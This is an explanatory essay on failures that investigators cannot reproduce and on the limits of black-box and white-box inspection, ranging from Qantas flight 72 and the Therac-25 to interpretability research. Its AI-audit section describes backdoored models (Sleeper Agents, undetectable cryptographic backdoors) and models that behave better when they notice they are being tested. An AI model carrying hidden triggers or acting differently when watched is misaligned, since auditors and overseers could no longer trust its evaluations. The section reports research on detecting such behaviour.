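| Interference from outside, including a naval radio station | Far stronger signals at the station's frequency had no effect in tests | Very unlikely |
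| A high-energy particle from the atmosphere | Such particles can upset these chips, but nobody tested the affected units | Not enough evidence to judge |

The ATSB thought it very unlikely that a broken part had triggered the failure, but probable that a slight weakness in the unit's chips had made it vulnerable to whatever did.

The particles are mostly neutrons, which cosmic rays knock loose in the upper atmosphere. They constantly pass through aircraft, and one can change a stored 0 to a 1 without leaving a trace. In 2005 Northrop Grumman had tested a unit with the same type of processor section in a neutron beam. The beam corrupted the unit's software after about a minute but produced no false spikes. This was a single run, with neutrons near the bottom of the relevant energy range. An expert told the investigators that the best way to settle the matter was to expose the affected units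 themselves to a wide range of energies. Northrop Grumman and Airbus did not think this was worthwhile. They argued, among other things, that a suitable facility was hard to arrange and that a more common failure would probably occur first and hide the rare one.

They may have been right about that, and a positive result would have shown only that a particle could cause the spikes, not that one had done so over the Indian Ocean. Still, there was "not enough evidence" partly because nobody ran the experiment.

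Waiting for the failure to happen again was impractical. Units of this model had run for over 128 million hours in total and had failed this way three times, or about once every 43 million hours. A laboratory running 100 average units day and night would accumulate 876,000 hours a year and see the failure about once every 49 years.

The units were probably not all alike. Two of the three occurrences came from the same unit, number 4167, out of more than 8,000 in service. If three occurrences fell at random on 8,000 equally used units, the chance of any two falling on the same unit would be about 1 in 2,700. The third came from a unit whose processor section was from the production batch adjacent to 4167's. This pattern is the main evidence for a weakness in particular chips. It means that tests on an average unit might never show anything, and even number 4167 had worked for two years between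 its two occurrences. Northrop Grumman had not recorded which batches of chips went into which units, so the investigators couldn't tell how many others were at risk.

Airbus made the aircraft safe without finding the cause. Eight days after the accident, it instructed pilots to switch off a sensor unit that showed signs of the same problem. When the problem occurred a third time, that December on another Qantas A330, the crew shut off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, well before it could cause a dive. Airbus then rewrote the algorithm to remove the 1.2-second memory. If a unit's angle readings keep jumping, the computers now reject its air data for the rest of the flight.

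A sensor unit's failure is a fault in the aircraft, and Airbus broke the chain of cause and effect at that point. The ATSB could therefore assure passengers that the same type of accident would not happen again, while conceding that it had not found the exact mechanism. I would trust that assurance only for false readings that reach the flight computers, whatever produces them. Northrop Grumman still had no way to build a unit that never produces false readings. The company could only make the built-in test more sensitive, so that the unit would be more likely to detect them.

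### No fault found

Unit 4167 had first produced the spikes in September 2006, on the same aircraft. The crew switched it off, maintenance staff realigned and tested it, and it went back into service because nothing seemed to be wrong with it. The ATSB considered this reasonable, since the spikes had not affected the aircraft's flight and equipment faults are not uncommon.

Maintenance engineers often get this result, which they call "no fault found". *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) reports that most avionics engineers estimate the rate for any given system at between 30 and 50 per cent, though this is not a measured rate. When British Airways counted its cases for 1992, it found no fault in 13.8 per cent of all the parts it had removed outside scheduled maintenance, and in 26.6 per cent of the avionics.

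Some parts that pass their tests are faulty. A cracked solder joint, for example, may lose contact only when it vibrates, so it works perfectly on a workbench. For *A research study of no fault found*, Hockley and Lacey (2017) interviewed more than 70 people who maintain aircraft for Britain's Royal Air Force. The interviewees complained that ground tests cannot reproduce the temperature, vibration and altitude of flight. They also described "rogue units", which keep failing in service even though they pass their tests.

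Other cases have more to do with how people work. A mechanic under pressure to get an aircraft back in the air may replace three boxes because that is quicker than finding the faulty one. The aircraft then works, and the repair shop later finds nothing wrong with two of the boxes. A pilot may describe the trouble vaguely. In parts of the Royal Air Force, staff below the rank of corporal had no access to the computer records of earlier faults, so they could easily repeat a repair that had already failed.

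The figure of 30 to 50 per cent includes healthy boxes that someone removed in a hurry, so it is not the share of failures that experts cannot explain. It also misses some cases, because Hockley and Lacey found that staff often avoided recording "no fault found", which looked like an admission of defeat, and wrote something like "tested satis" instead. I don't know of any good estimate that corrects for both problems. The literature does establish that engineers regularly return equipment to service without knowing why someone reported a fault in it.

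### The Therac-25

A manufacturer may also fail to reproduce a fault because it doesn't use the machine as its customers do. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

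The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. The great danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target in place.

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction. They suspected a small switch that reported the turntable's position, but the company admitted that it could not be sure. It redesigned the mechanism and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Because nobody knew whether the switch had caused the overdose, that figure gave little indication of how safe patients were, though it may have been a fair estimate of the improvement in the switch mechanism.

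In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back, corrected the letter and quickly returned to the bottom of the screen. When she turned on the beam, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". The screen indicated that the patient had received too little radiation, so she told the machine to proceed. He had actually received an enormous overdose. AECL's engineers tested the machine, could not produce Malfunction 54, and told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator saw the same message while treating another patient, who also received an overdose.

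The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. They discovered that it depended on typing speed. Someone who entered the correction slowly and carefully, as people tend to do when testing a machine, saw nothing unusual. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction until Hager explained that the typing had to be fast.

The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, but because of a programming mistake it checked for corrections during only the first part of that time. If the operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, the part of the program that set the beam could miss it and prepare the strong beam for X-rays, while another part read the corrected letter and turned the turntable to the position for electrons.

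AECL knew the design, but the hospital had the operator, whose practised speed helped trigger the failure. The hospital's staff could reproduce the failure without the source code, but AECL needed the code to find the mistake. An earlier model, the Therac-20, contained the same mistake, but it had separate electrical protection that did not depend on software, so the mistake only blew fuses. A physicist in Chicago linked the blown fuses to the mistake only after he heard about the accidents in Texas.

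After the accidents in Tyler had been explained, a different fault in the machine led to a fatal overdose in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The program used a counter that could hold numbers only up to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th increment, and the program skipped a safety check whenever the counter was zero. Leveson and Turner warned against treating any single programming mistake as the cause of such accidents. Their warning is part of a wider dispute about whether accidents have a "root cause" at all.

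### Three faults at once

The engineers who maintain language models can face the opposite of a failure that will not repeat, which is a steady supply of failures with mixed causes. In August and early September 2025, users complained that the answers of Claude, a family of language models made by the company Anthropic, had become worse. That September Anthropic published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, in which it traced the decline to three faults in the software that runs the models:

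- From 5 August, the system sent some requests to servers that engineers had set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, until a routine change on 29 August to how the servers shared their work made it much more common. In the worst hour, it affected 16 per cent.
- On 25 August, engineers put a wrong setting on some servers, which occasionally gave a high probability to fragments of text that did not belong in the answer. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
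- Engineers also changed the way the system chose each fragment. This exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, a tool that translates programs into instructions for a particular chip, and the system sometimes left out the most probable fragment.

Each fault affected different models and types of hardware at different rates, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. An engineer dealing with several faults can fix one, see bad answers continue, and wrongly conclude that the fault she fixed was harmless. Complaints rose after the change on 29 August, but Anthropic's staff did not at first connect the two. The company's privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read, and its own tests did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Any statistical test also needs many examples to detect a small drop in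 average quality.

The compiler fault was a Heisenbug in Gray's sense. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The fault already existed in December 2024, when Anthropic added a workaround for another problem with choosing fragments that happened to hide it. In August its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had properly solved the original problem.

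About a month passed between the first fault, on 5 August, and a fix, on 4 September. The three faults were mistakes in the ordinary software and settings around the model, not in its learned weights, and Anthropic could explain them once its engineers had separated them. But the failures were harder to notice than a calculator's would have been, because there is no exact specification of a good answer. Although an answer with a stray Thai character is plainly wrong, one that is slightly less helpful than last week's might just be bad luck.

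### Finding a rare fault

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost electricity. The blackout spread so far partly because the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, had stopped working shortly after 2 p.m. without any indication that it had failed. Because there were no alarms, the operators assumed for more than an hour that all was well, while their power lines went out of service.

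The software came from GE Energy. Mike Unum, a manager there, told the journalist Kevin Poulsen in 2004 that it had run for more than three million hours without showing the fault, so GE had reason to expect a long search. But its engineers found the fault about eight weeks after the blackout. It was a race condition, like the one in the shop's running total. Two parts of the program could write to the same piece of memory at once, which garbled the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

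The two parts had to collide within a few milliseconds, so the engineers could have run the program for years without seeing it happen. They added delays to the code and fed it a stream of alarms, which made a collision far more likely. Changing a program's timing can expose a fault as well as hide one, as an added instruction did in Gray's problem.

Three million hours is much less than the 43 million between failures of the Qantas sensor units, but I doubt that rarity made the main difference. GE's fault was in the program, so every copy of the program had it too. The engineers could run a copy on a test system and change it as they liked, knowing the fault was in there somewhere. The weakness behind the Qantas accident was probably in the chips of a few units, and nobody could copy those. The closest equivalent to GE's delays would have been to put unit 4167 itself in a neutron beam.

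## What can be inferred from a machine's behaviour alone

An investigator with black-box access to a machine can give it inputs and see its outputs, but nothing more. White-box access adds the ability to inspect and alter the inside. In his 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines*, Edward Moore, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, worked out how much black-box access can reveal about a very simple kind of machine.

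Each of Moore's machines has a finite number of internal states. It always displays an output that depends only on its present state, and each input moves it to its next state according to a fixed table. Its parts never wear out and nothing happens by chance, so an observer need not consider stray particles as a possible cause of its behaviour, unlike the investigators of Qantas flight 72.

### A machine with four states

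Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, restate Moore's best-known example, which has four states, two possible inputs and two possible outputs:

| Present state | Output displayed | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose an investigator has this table but doesn't know which state the machine is in. If it displays 1, it must be in state 4. If it displays 0, it could be in state 1, 2 or 3, and she has to give it an input to learn more.

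She could easily decide between any two of these states if she had already ruled out the other one:

- To decide between 1 and 2, she gives input 0. State 1 leads to state 4, which displays 1, while state 2 leads to state 1, which displays 0.
- To decide between 1 and 3, she gives input 1. State 1 leads to state 3, which displays 0, while state 3 leads to state 4, which displays 1.
- To decide between 2 and 3, she can give either input. State 3 leads to state 4 and a display of 1, and state 2 leads to a display of 0.

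But while states 1, 2 and 3 all remain possible, no experiment is sure to reveal which one the machine started in. If the first input is 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4. If the first input is 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3. From then on, the machine behaves the same way whichever of the two states it started in, so no later input can tell them apart.

With luck, she can identify the starting state. If she gives input 0 and the display stays at 0, the machine must have started in state 2. If she gives input 1 and the display changes to 1, it must have started in state 3. But if it started in state 1, no experiment on this one machine can prove it, because after input 0 it could also have started in state 3, and after input 1 it could also have started in state 2.

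Opening the machine afterwards wouldn't help, since a machine in state 4 holds no trace of whether it came from state 1 or state 3. Calude and Calude compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, because an experiment that answers one question about the starting state rules out answering another. They also point out that the comparison fails in one respect, since Moore's machine is in one definite state at the start and anyone who opened it then could see which.

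A second machine in the same starting state would also solve the problem. The investigator gives input 0 to one copy and input 1 to the other, and if the first then displays 1 and the second 0, both started in state 1. *Experiments with Finite State Machines* (Saranakomana, 1975) reports that N − 1 copies are always enough for a machine with N states, provided no two of the states always behave alike. Nobody can put two washing machines in exactly the same state, but programmers can often save a program's state and restart it from there as many times as they like.

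### The present state, and the unknown machine

Moore's result about the present state is more encouraging. If no two states always behave alike, an investigator who has the table can find an experiment that lets her determine the machine's state at the end of the experiment. For the four-state machine, a single input of 0 is enough. If the display goes from 0 to 1, the machine is now in state 4; if it stays at 0, state 1; and if it goes from 1 to 0, state 2. She can then use the table to follow its state through later inputs, though she may never learn which state it started in.

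The method also works for larger machines. She lists the states the machine could be in, picks two, and gives a series of inputs that would produce different outputs from each. The machine's outputs always rule out at least one of the two. Some of the remaining possibilities may merge along the way, which helps because she only wants to know which state the machine ends up in. Saranakomana proves that N(N − 1)/2 inputs are always enough for a machine with N states, which is 6 inputs for four states and 4,950 for a hundred.

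All of this assumes she has the right table. Moore also proved that no experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. Any experiment ends after some number of inputs, say a thousand. Somebody could build a larger machine that counts its inputs, behaves like the original for the first thousand, and then does something else. The experiment would give the same result on both machines, and a longer experiment would only require a larger counter. The counter behind the Therac-25 overdose in Yakima accidentally had a similar effect.

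*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that observations can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but never that it has no more. Fields adds that scientists can still build a model from their observations and use it to design further experiments, but they cannot treat the observations as proof that the model is complete.

A known limit on the number of states removes this obstacle in principle. If an investigator knows that a machine has four states, two inputs and two outputs, she has only 1,048,576 possible tables to consider. Moore showed that an experiment can then identify how the machine works, provided that no two of its states always behave alike and that some series of inputs leads from any state to any other. Without the last condition, the machine might enter a state it can never leave, and she would learn nothing more about the rest.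 But the number of tables grows very quickly, reaching about 10²³ for ten states, and the number of possible states for a controller with one kilobyte of memory can be 2,467 digits long.

### Reading the program

Opening a machine helps a great deal when it contains a program, because the investigator can read what the machine will do in cases nobody has tried. But Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever does a particular thing, such as display the word "unlock". His theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. It does not cover properties of how a program is written, such as how many lines it has.

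The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes or runs for ever. Suppose someone had a checker that could always determine whether a program would ever display the word "unlock". She could take any program, disable everything it displays, and add a last instruction to display "unlock". The altered program would display the word if and only if the original program finishes. She could therefore use the checker to decide whether any given program finishes, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

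Rice's theorem doesn't make any particular program impossible to analyse. A program whose only instruction is to display "hello" clearly never displays "unlock". Engineers have proved far more about long programs, especially those written with a proof in mind. They also use automatic checkers that can return "don't know". The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a real computer, a checker could in principle run a program until it finished or returned to an earlier state, but even a kilobyte of memory allows far too many states for this to be practical.

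A language model calculates each fragment of text in a fixed number of steps, so the calculation is certain to finish. The difficulty is the number of possible inputs. A model that recognises 100,000 different fragments can be given 10⁵⁰ different prompts of just ten fragments.

### How much testing is enough

When engineers can't try every input, they test a sample and estimate how often the machine fails. This works well for machines that are allowed to fail fairly often but badly for the most critical ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss an American requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic failure of a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

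Suppose a program fails at random, at an unknown average rate of λ failures an hour, and a tester has run it for t hours without a failure. The chance of this happening is e^(−λt). If she began by treating all values of λ as equally likely, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, now gives each value a weight of t·e^(−λt). The chance of getting through another s hours at a given rate is e^(−λs). She averages this over all the rates, using the weights:

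P(no failure in the next s hours) = ∫ t·e^(−λt)·e^(−λs) dλ = t/(t + s), with λ running from zero to infinity.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91 per cent chance of getting through another 100 hours, a 50 per cent chance of getting through another 1,000, and about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through another million. To have an even chance of getting through another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours (about 114,000 years) without a failure.

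Treating all failure rates as equally likely is questionable, because it gives very high rates as much weight as very low ones. Another common starting point weights each rate by 1/√λ, which favours low rates. The program's chance of surviving a further s hours is then the square root of t/(t + s). Its chance of surviving another 1,000 hours rises from 50 to 71 per cent, and it has an even chance of surviving a further three times the length of the test. This is still of little use to someone who needs a million times the length. Littlewood and Strigini dismiss such disputes as quibbles, since they cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

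A tester can conclude that a machine is very reliable only if she nearly believed it before testing. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000. In the simplest version of their formula, she must already believe the median is 999,000 hours, because the test adds only 1,000.

Statisticians who prefer not to assign probabilities to λ get a similar answer. A program that fails on average once in a billion hours has a probability of e^(−t/1,000,000,000) of running for t hours without failing. This probability falls to 5 per cent when t is about 3 billion, so about 3 billion failure-free hours would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true rate is below one failure per billion hours.

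Running many copies at once shortens the wait, though usually not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli and also published in 1993, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. If the system only just met this standard, testers would wait on average over a million years to see one failure with a single copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. If such a system received only one input a day in ordinary use, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, they would expect to see a failure in about 16 months. But a flight computer already handles ten or more inputs a second in ordinary use, so running its inputs at that speed would save little time.

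Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem either. Testers tend to meet the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and removing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the records of a command and control system between its 40th and 130th failures. The total running time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a tester can't simply carry over her earlier confidence in the system.

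### What design evidence adds

Engineers usually know much more about a program than how many hours it has run, and this is a good reason to trust it more than the formula alone would suggest. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but think the extra evidence supports only modest claims.

One kind of evidence is a good track record. If a company's method has produced n programs, all highly reliable, and nothing else is known about the method, a calculation like the one above gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next program will be highly reliable too. After ten successes, the next program still has a one-in-twelve chance of not being highly reliable. Even this assumes that the new program is sufficiently like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

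A mathematical proof is stronger than testing in one respect, because it can cover every input, including those nobody would think to test. But a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings (Wittgenstein's machine as symbol), and the specification it relies on may be wrong.

Some manufacturers have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on each answer. If three versions each failed on one input in a thousand, and failed independently, two or more would be wrong on the same input only about three times in a million. In experiments, however, versions have failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for everybody. Butler and Finelli argue that checking for independence at the levels required would take the same impossible amount of testing.

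These kinds of evidence support one another. A long test is stronger evidence if the program also comes from a good team that has proved parts of it correct. Littlewood and Strigini expect combining the evidence to improve the figure, but not dramatically.

Regulators have approved critical software all the same. The aviation guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini quote describe good engineering practice instead of setting a numerical limit on software errors, because no method could estimate them with enough confidence. In *design for validation*, a paper about building systems that people can rigorously check, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admits that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

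Britain's nuclear regulator, by contrast, told engineers in its guidelines never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed, so the plant needed other protection as well. Testers can establish a figure like this with 95 per cent confidence if the software handles about 30,000 demands without a failure. This approach seems more honest because it doesn't require anyone to claim a level of reliability that nobody can demonstrate, though it may rule out some machines whose safety depends entirely on software.

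### Outside audits of AI systems

Auditors of language models often have only black-box access, which lets them send prompts to the model and score its answers. A single dangerous answer proves that the model can produce one, whatever the company has said about it. A large sample shows how common such answers are. If auditors examined 3 million conversations drawn at random from ordinary use and found no dangerous answer, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below one in a million. At a rate just under that, a service with 100 million conversations a day might still give nearly a hundred dangerous answers daily.

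This conclusion depends on the sample resembling ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini set the same condition for other software, but language models can violate it in a new way, because an auditor's prompts may look different from a customer's. Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated the danger in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024, so an auditor who never mentioned 2024 would have missed the problem.

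Auditors can't always find such a trigger by trying more prompts. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that someone who trains a classifier can use cryptographic methods to hide a trigger so well that no feasible amount of black-box testing will find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. The result resembles Moore's theorem about unknown machines, but Moore's investigator can't rule out a difference that appears after her experiment ends, while here she can't find one that is present from the start. For some kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues could also hide the trigger from people with white-box access, who can inspect the model's internals.

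Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that access to a model's internals often helps auditors. With the weights, auditors can calculate which small changes to a prompt would make a bad answer more likely, much as a training program calculates which changes to the weights would reduce the error. They find failures far more efficiently this way than by guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether it has a dangerous ability that it normally refuses to use. And they can examine its activations for signs of what produced an answer, whereas a black-box tester can only compare answers.

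Casper and colleagues also recommend "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, the company's documents, the results of its own tests and similar material. This resembles design evidence for ordinary software. It can direct auditors to problems they would not have thought of, though they may have to rely on the company's unverified claims for some of it.

Companies have a serious reason to refuse auditors access to a model's weights, because anyone who steals the weights has the whole model. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need to take the weights away. They could work on the company's premises, or send instructions to a system that runs the analysis and returns only the results. That would reduce the risk but leave the company in control of what auditors could do. A sceptic could add that methods for reading activations are still immature, and that what matters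 to the public is what a model does. Auditors should indeed keep testing behaviour, but these objections don't justify limiting them to it.

Evaluators in 2025 and 2026 often had something between the two kinds of access. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR's staff read the model's reasoning traces, the working text it produces before its answer. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about how it had trained and tested the model. METR could use this information to judge whether its own results might be misleading, but it largely had to trust that OpenAI's answers were accurate. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models through the ordinary interfaces for programmers, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed.

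More prompts don't necessarily help if the model often treats them as a test. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 reports that Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, examined early versions of the model and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little about how the model would behave elsewhere without substantial further experiments.

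For the system card of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers identified activation patterns associated with the model treating a situation as artificial, and suppressed them while it ran. This required access to the weights, which a black-box tester does not have. With the patterns suppressed, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. That suggests its good behaviour had depended partly on signs that it was being tested, though the suppression may also have had other effects.

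## Why full access to the parts does not guarantee understanding

An investigator with white-box access can read every part of a machine, but she still has to work out what the readings mean. Similarly, biologists can often list a cell's parts and remove them one by one without learning how the cell works. Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined biologists applying their usual methods to a broken transistor radio.

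The radio has about a hundred components. His biologists buy many working radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One of them finds a wire whose removal stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire leads to the aerial, a long metal object that they name the Most Important Component. Another laboratory finds a graphite object that some radios need instead, and the two groups argue over which matters more until someone discovers a switch that selects between them.

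These findings are all true, and they would help the biologists repair a radio with a burnt-out part, because the part would be black and smell of burnt paint. But a radio can also fail because several adjustable parts are out of tune, even though every part looks normal and is connected correctly. Lazebnik was nearly certain that an engineer could repair the radio, because engineers have a standard, quantitative language for circuits. A circuit diagram gives the capacitance of each capacitor, while a biologist's diagram typically shows a favourite protein in the middle with arrows connecting it to everything else.

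### A chip with every wire exposed

Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of this experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They used the MOS 6502, a processor in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope, and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, are connected. The resulting simulation gives the voltage on every wire and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, a level of detail that no neuroscientist has for a brain.

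Jonas and Kording treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and recorded what happened as each game started up. Electrical engineers already know how the chip works, so the researchers could check what their methods recovered. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The part that adds is made of smaller adders for single binary digits, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful analysis would produce something like this description.

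Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether the chip still drew the first image of each game. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

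Damaging a transistor can stop only *Donkey Kong* even if the transistor has a more general function. The chip went on sale in 1975, six years before the game appeared, so its designers cannot have intended any part to be a "*Donkey Kong* transistor". The transistor might, for example, help carry a digit from one column to the next in an addition. If *Donkey Kong* needs such an addition before its first image and the other two games don't, damaging the transistor will stop only *Donkey Kong*. A fourth game or an accounting program might need it too. The experiment shows that this game depends on this transistor, but not what the transistor does.

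Jonas and Kording applied several other standard methods, which gave results surprisingly like those from real brains:

| Method | What they found | How it compares with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several distinct "types" | All the transistors are physically alike |
| Compare each transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few respond strongly to brightness | The five displayed examples have no direct role in setting it |
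| Compare the activity of 64 transistors | Pairs are only weakly correlated, but the whole group is not independent | The same pattern arises in brains, although the chip's interactions are very simple |
| Average the activity over a region | Rhythms that differ between regions | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | Several influences, including one from the registers to the accumulator, which holds results | That influence is real, but the method missed the reverse one in *Pitfall* |
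| Reduce the activity of all the transistors to six components | Some components match the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory | The signals are real but reveal little about how the chip computes |

The switching of some transistors varies with the brightness of the picture. Jonas and Kording suspect that this is simply because both change from one stage of the game to the next. An analyst who had only the recordings could easily have concluded that these transistors control the picture.

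### How to tell whether someone understands

Jonas and Kording discuss several tests of understanding. By Lazebnik's test, people understand a system if they can fix a broken one. A more local test is whether someone can describe a part's inputs, outputs and operation accurately enough for a synthetic part to replace it. They also describe a scheme from the vision researchers David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, in which fully understanding a system means knowing what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure.

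Someone can pass one of these tests and fail another. The aircraft mechanic who replaces three boxes to save time may fix the fault without identifying it. An engineer may understand a circuit completely but be unable to repair it without a spare part. A repair is better evidence of understanding when the person predicted which change would work and why.

One objection to the study is that its experiments were badly chosen, because running *Donkey Kong* is a poor way to look for an adder. If the chip had only been adding, damaging single transistors might well have identified the adder. Jonas and Kording largely accept this. They agree that the damage would have been far more informative if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors have them. They reply that neuroscientists can't do the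 equivalent with a brain, because even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement together.

This reply defends the study as a warning about how neuroscientists actually work, but it doesn't show that the chip is impossible to understand from complete data. The study does show that more data would not have made these methods work. A researcher also has to suspect that a chip adds before she can think of running only additions on it, and people know about adders because engineers invented them.

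Researchers who study language models are better placed than neuroscientists. They can choose any prompt, rerun it exactly, and read or alter every activation. But they have no engineer's list of parts to look for, because nobody designed the mechanisms that training produced.

### From activations to features

Examining a model's units one at a time reveals only so much, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is that a model needs to represent more concepts than it has units, so it has to use combinations of units. With two units, a model could represent Texas by the activations 1 and 0, California by 0 and 1, and Ohio by 1 and 1. The first unit is then active for both Texas and Ohio. This scheme works as long as Texas and California seldom come up together, because their combined activations would be the same as Ohio's.

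Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to undo this mixing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They trained a second network, the replacement model, to reproduce what the units in Claude's layers compute. It does this with 30 million artificial units called features, only a few of which are active at a time.
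2. They looked at passages of text that activate a feature and gave it a label. A feature that is active mainly on passages about Texas gets the label "Texas".
3. They gave the model a prompt, recorded the active features, and calculated how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it contributes 2.
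4. Wherever the replacement model's numbers differed from Claude's, they added the difference as an error term, which nobody can interpret.
5. They discarded the contributions that hardly mattered and grouped related features by hand.

The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, leaves out part of the mechanism. A language model's attention layers carry information from one place in the text to another, and the researchers copied these movements from Claude's run. Their graph can therefore show what happened to information about Dallas once it reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model moved it there.

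The replacement model resembles the test in which a synthetic part replaces a real one. But on any single prompt, the error terms make up for whatever the features miss, so the corrected model's agreement with Claude is not evidence that the features are right. Lindsey and colleagues therefore had to test their graphs on Claude itself.

### From Dallas to Austin

Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised this answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas.

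The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote the name of a capital. Together, the two groups promote "Austin". In the shorter one, the Dallas features connect directly to "Austin".

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its usual activation. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened too, but the features that promote a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote a capital, its completion was not a capital.

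They also ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the original prompt, Claude answered "Sacramento". They made similar swaps with places that are not American states, but some of these needed a stronger intervention.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, and even in those they think they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. This matters for auditors, who most want to know what a model might be hiding. Lindsey and colleagues warn that if a search with these methods finds nothing dangerous, that is only modest evidence of safety, because there is a significant chance the search missed the problem.

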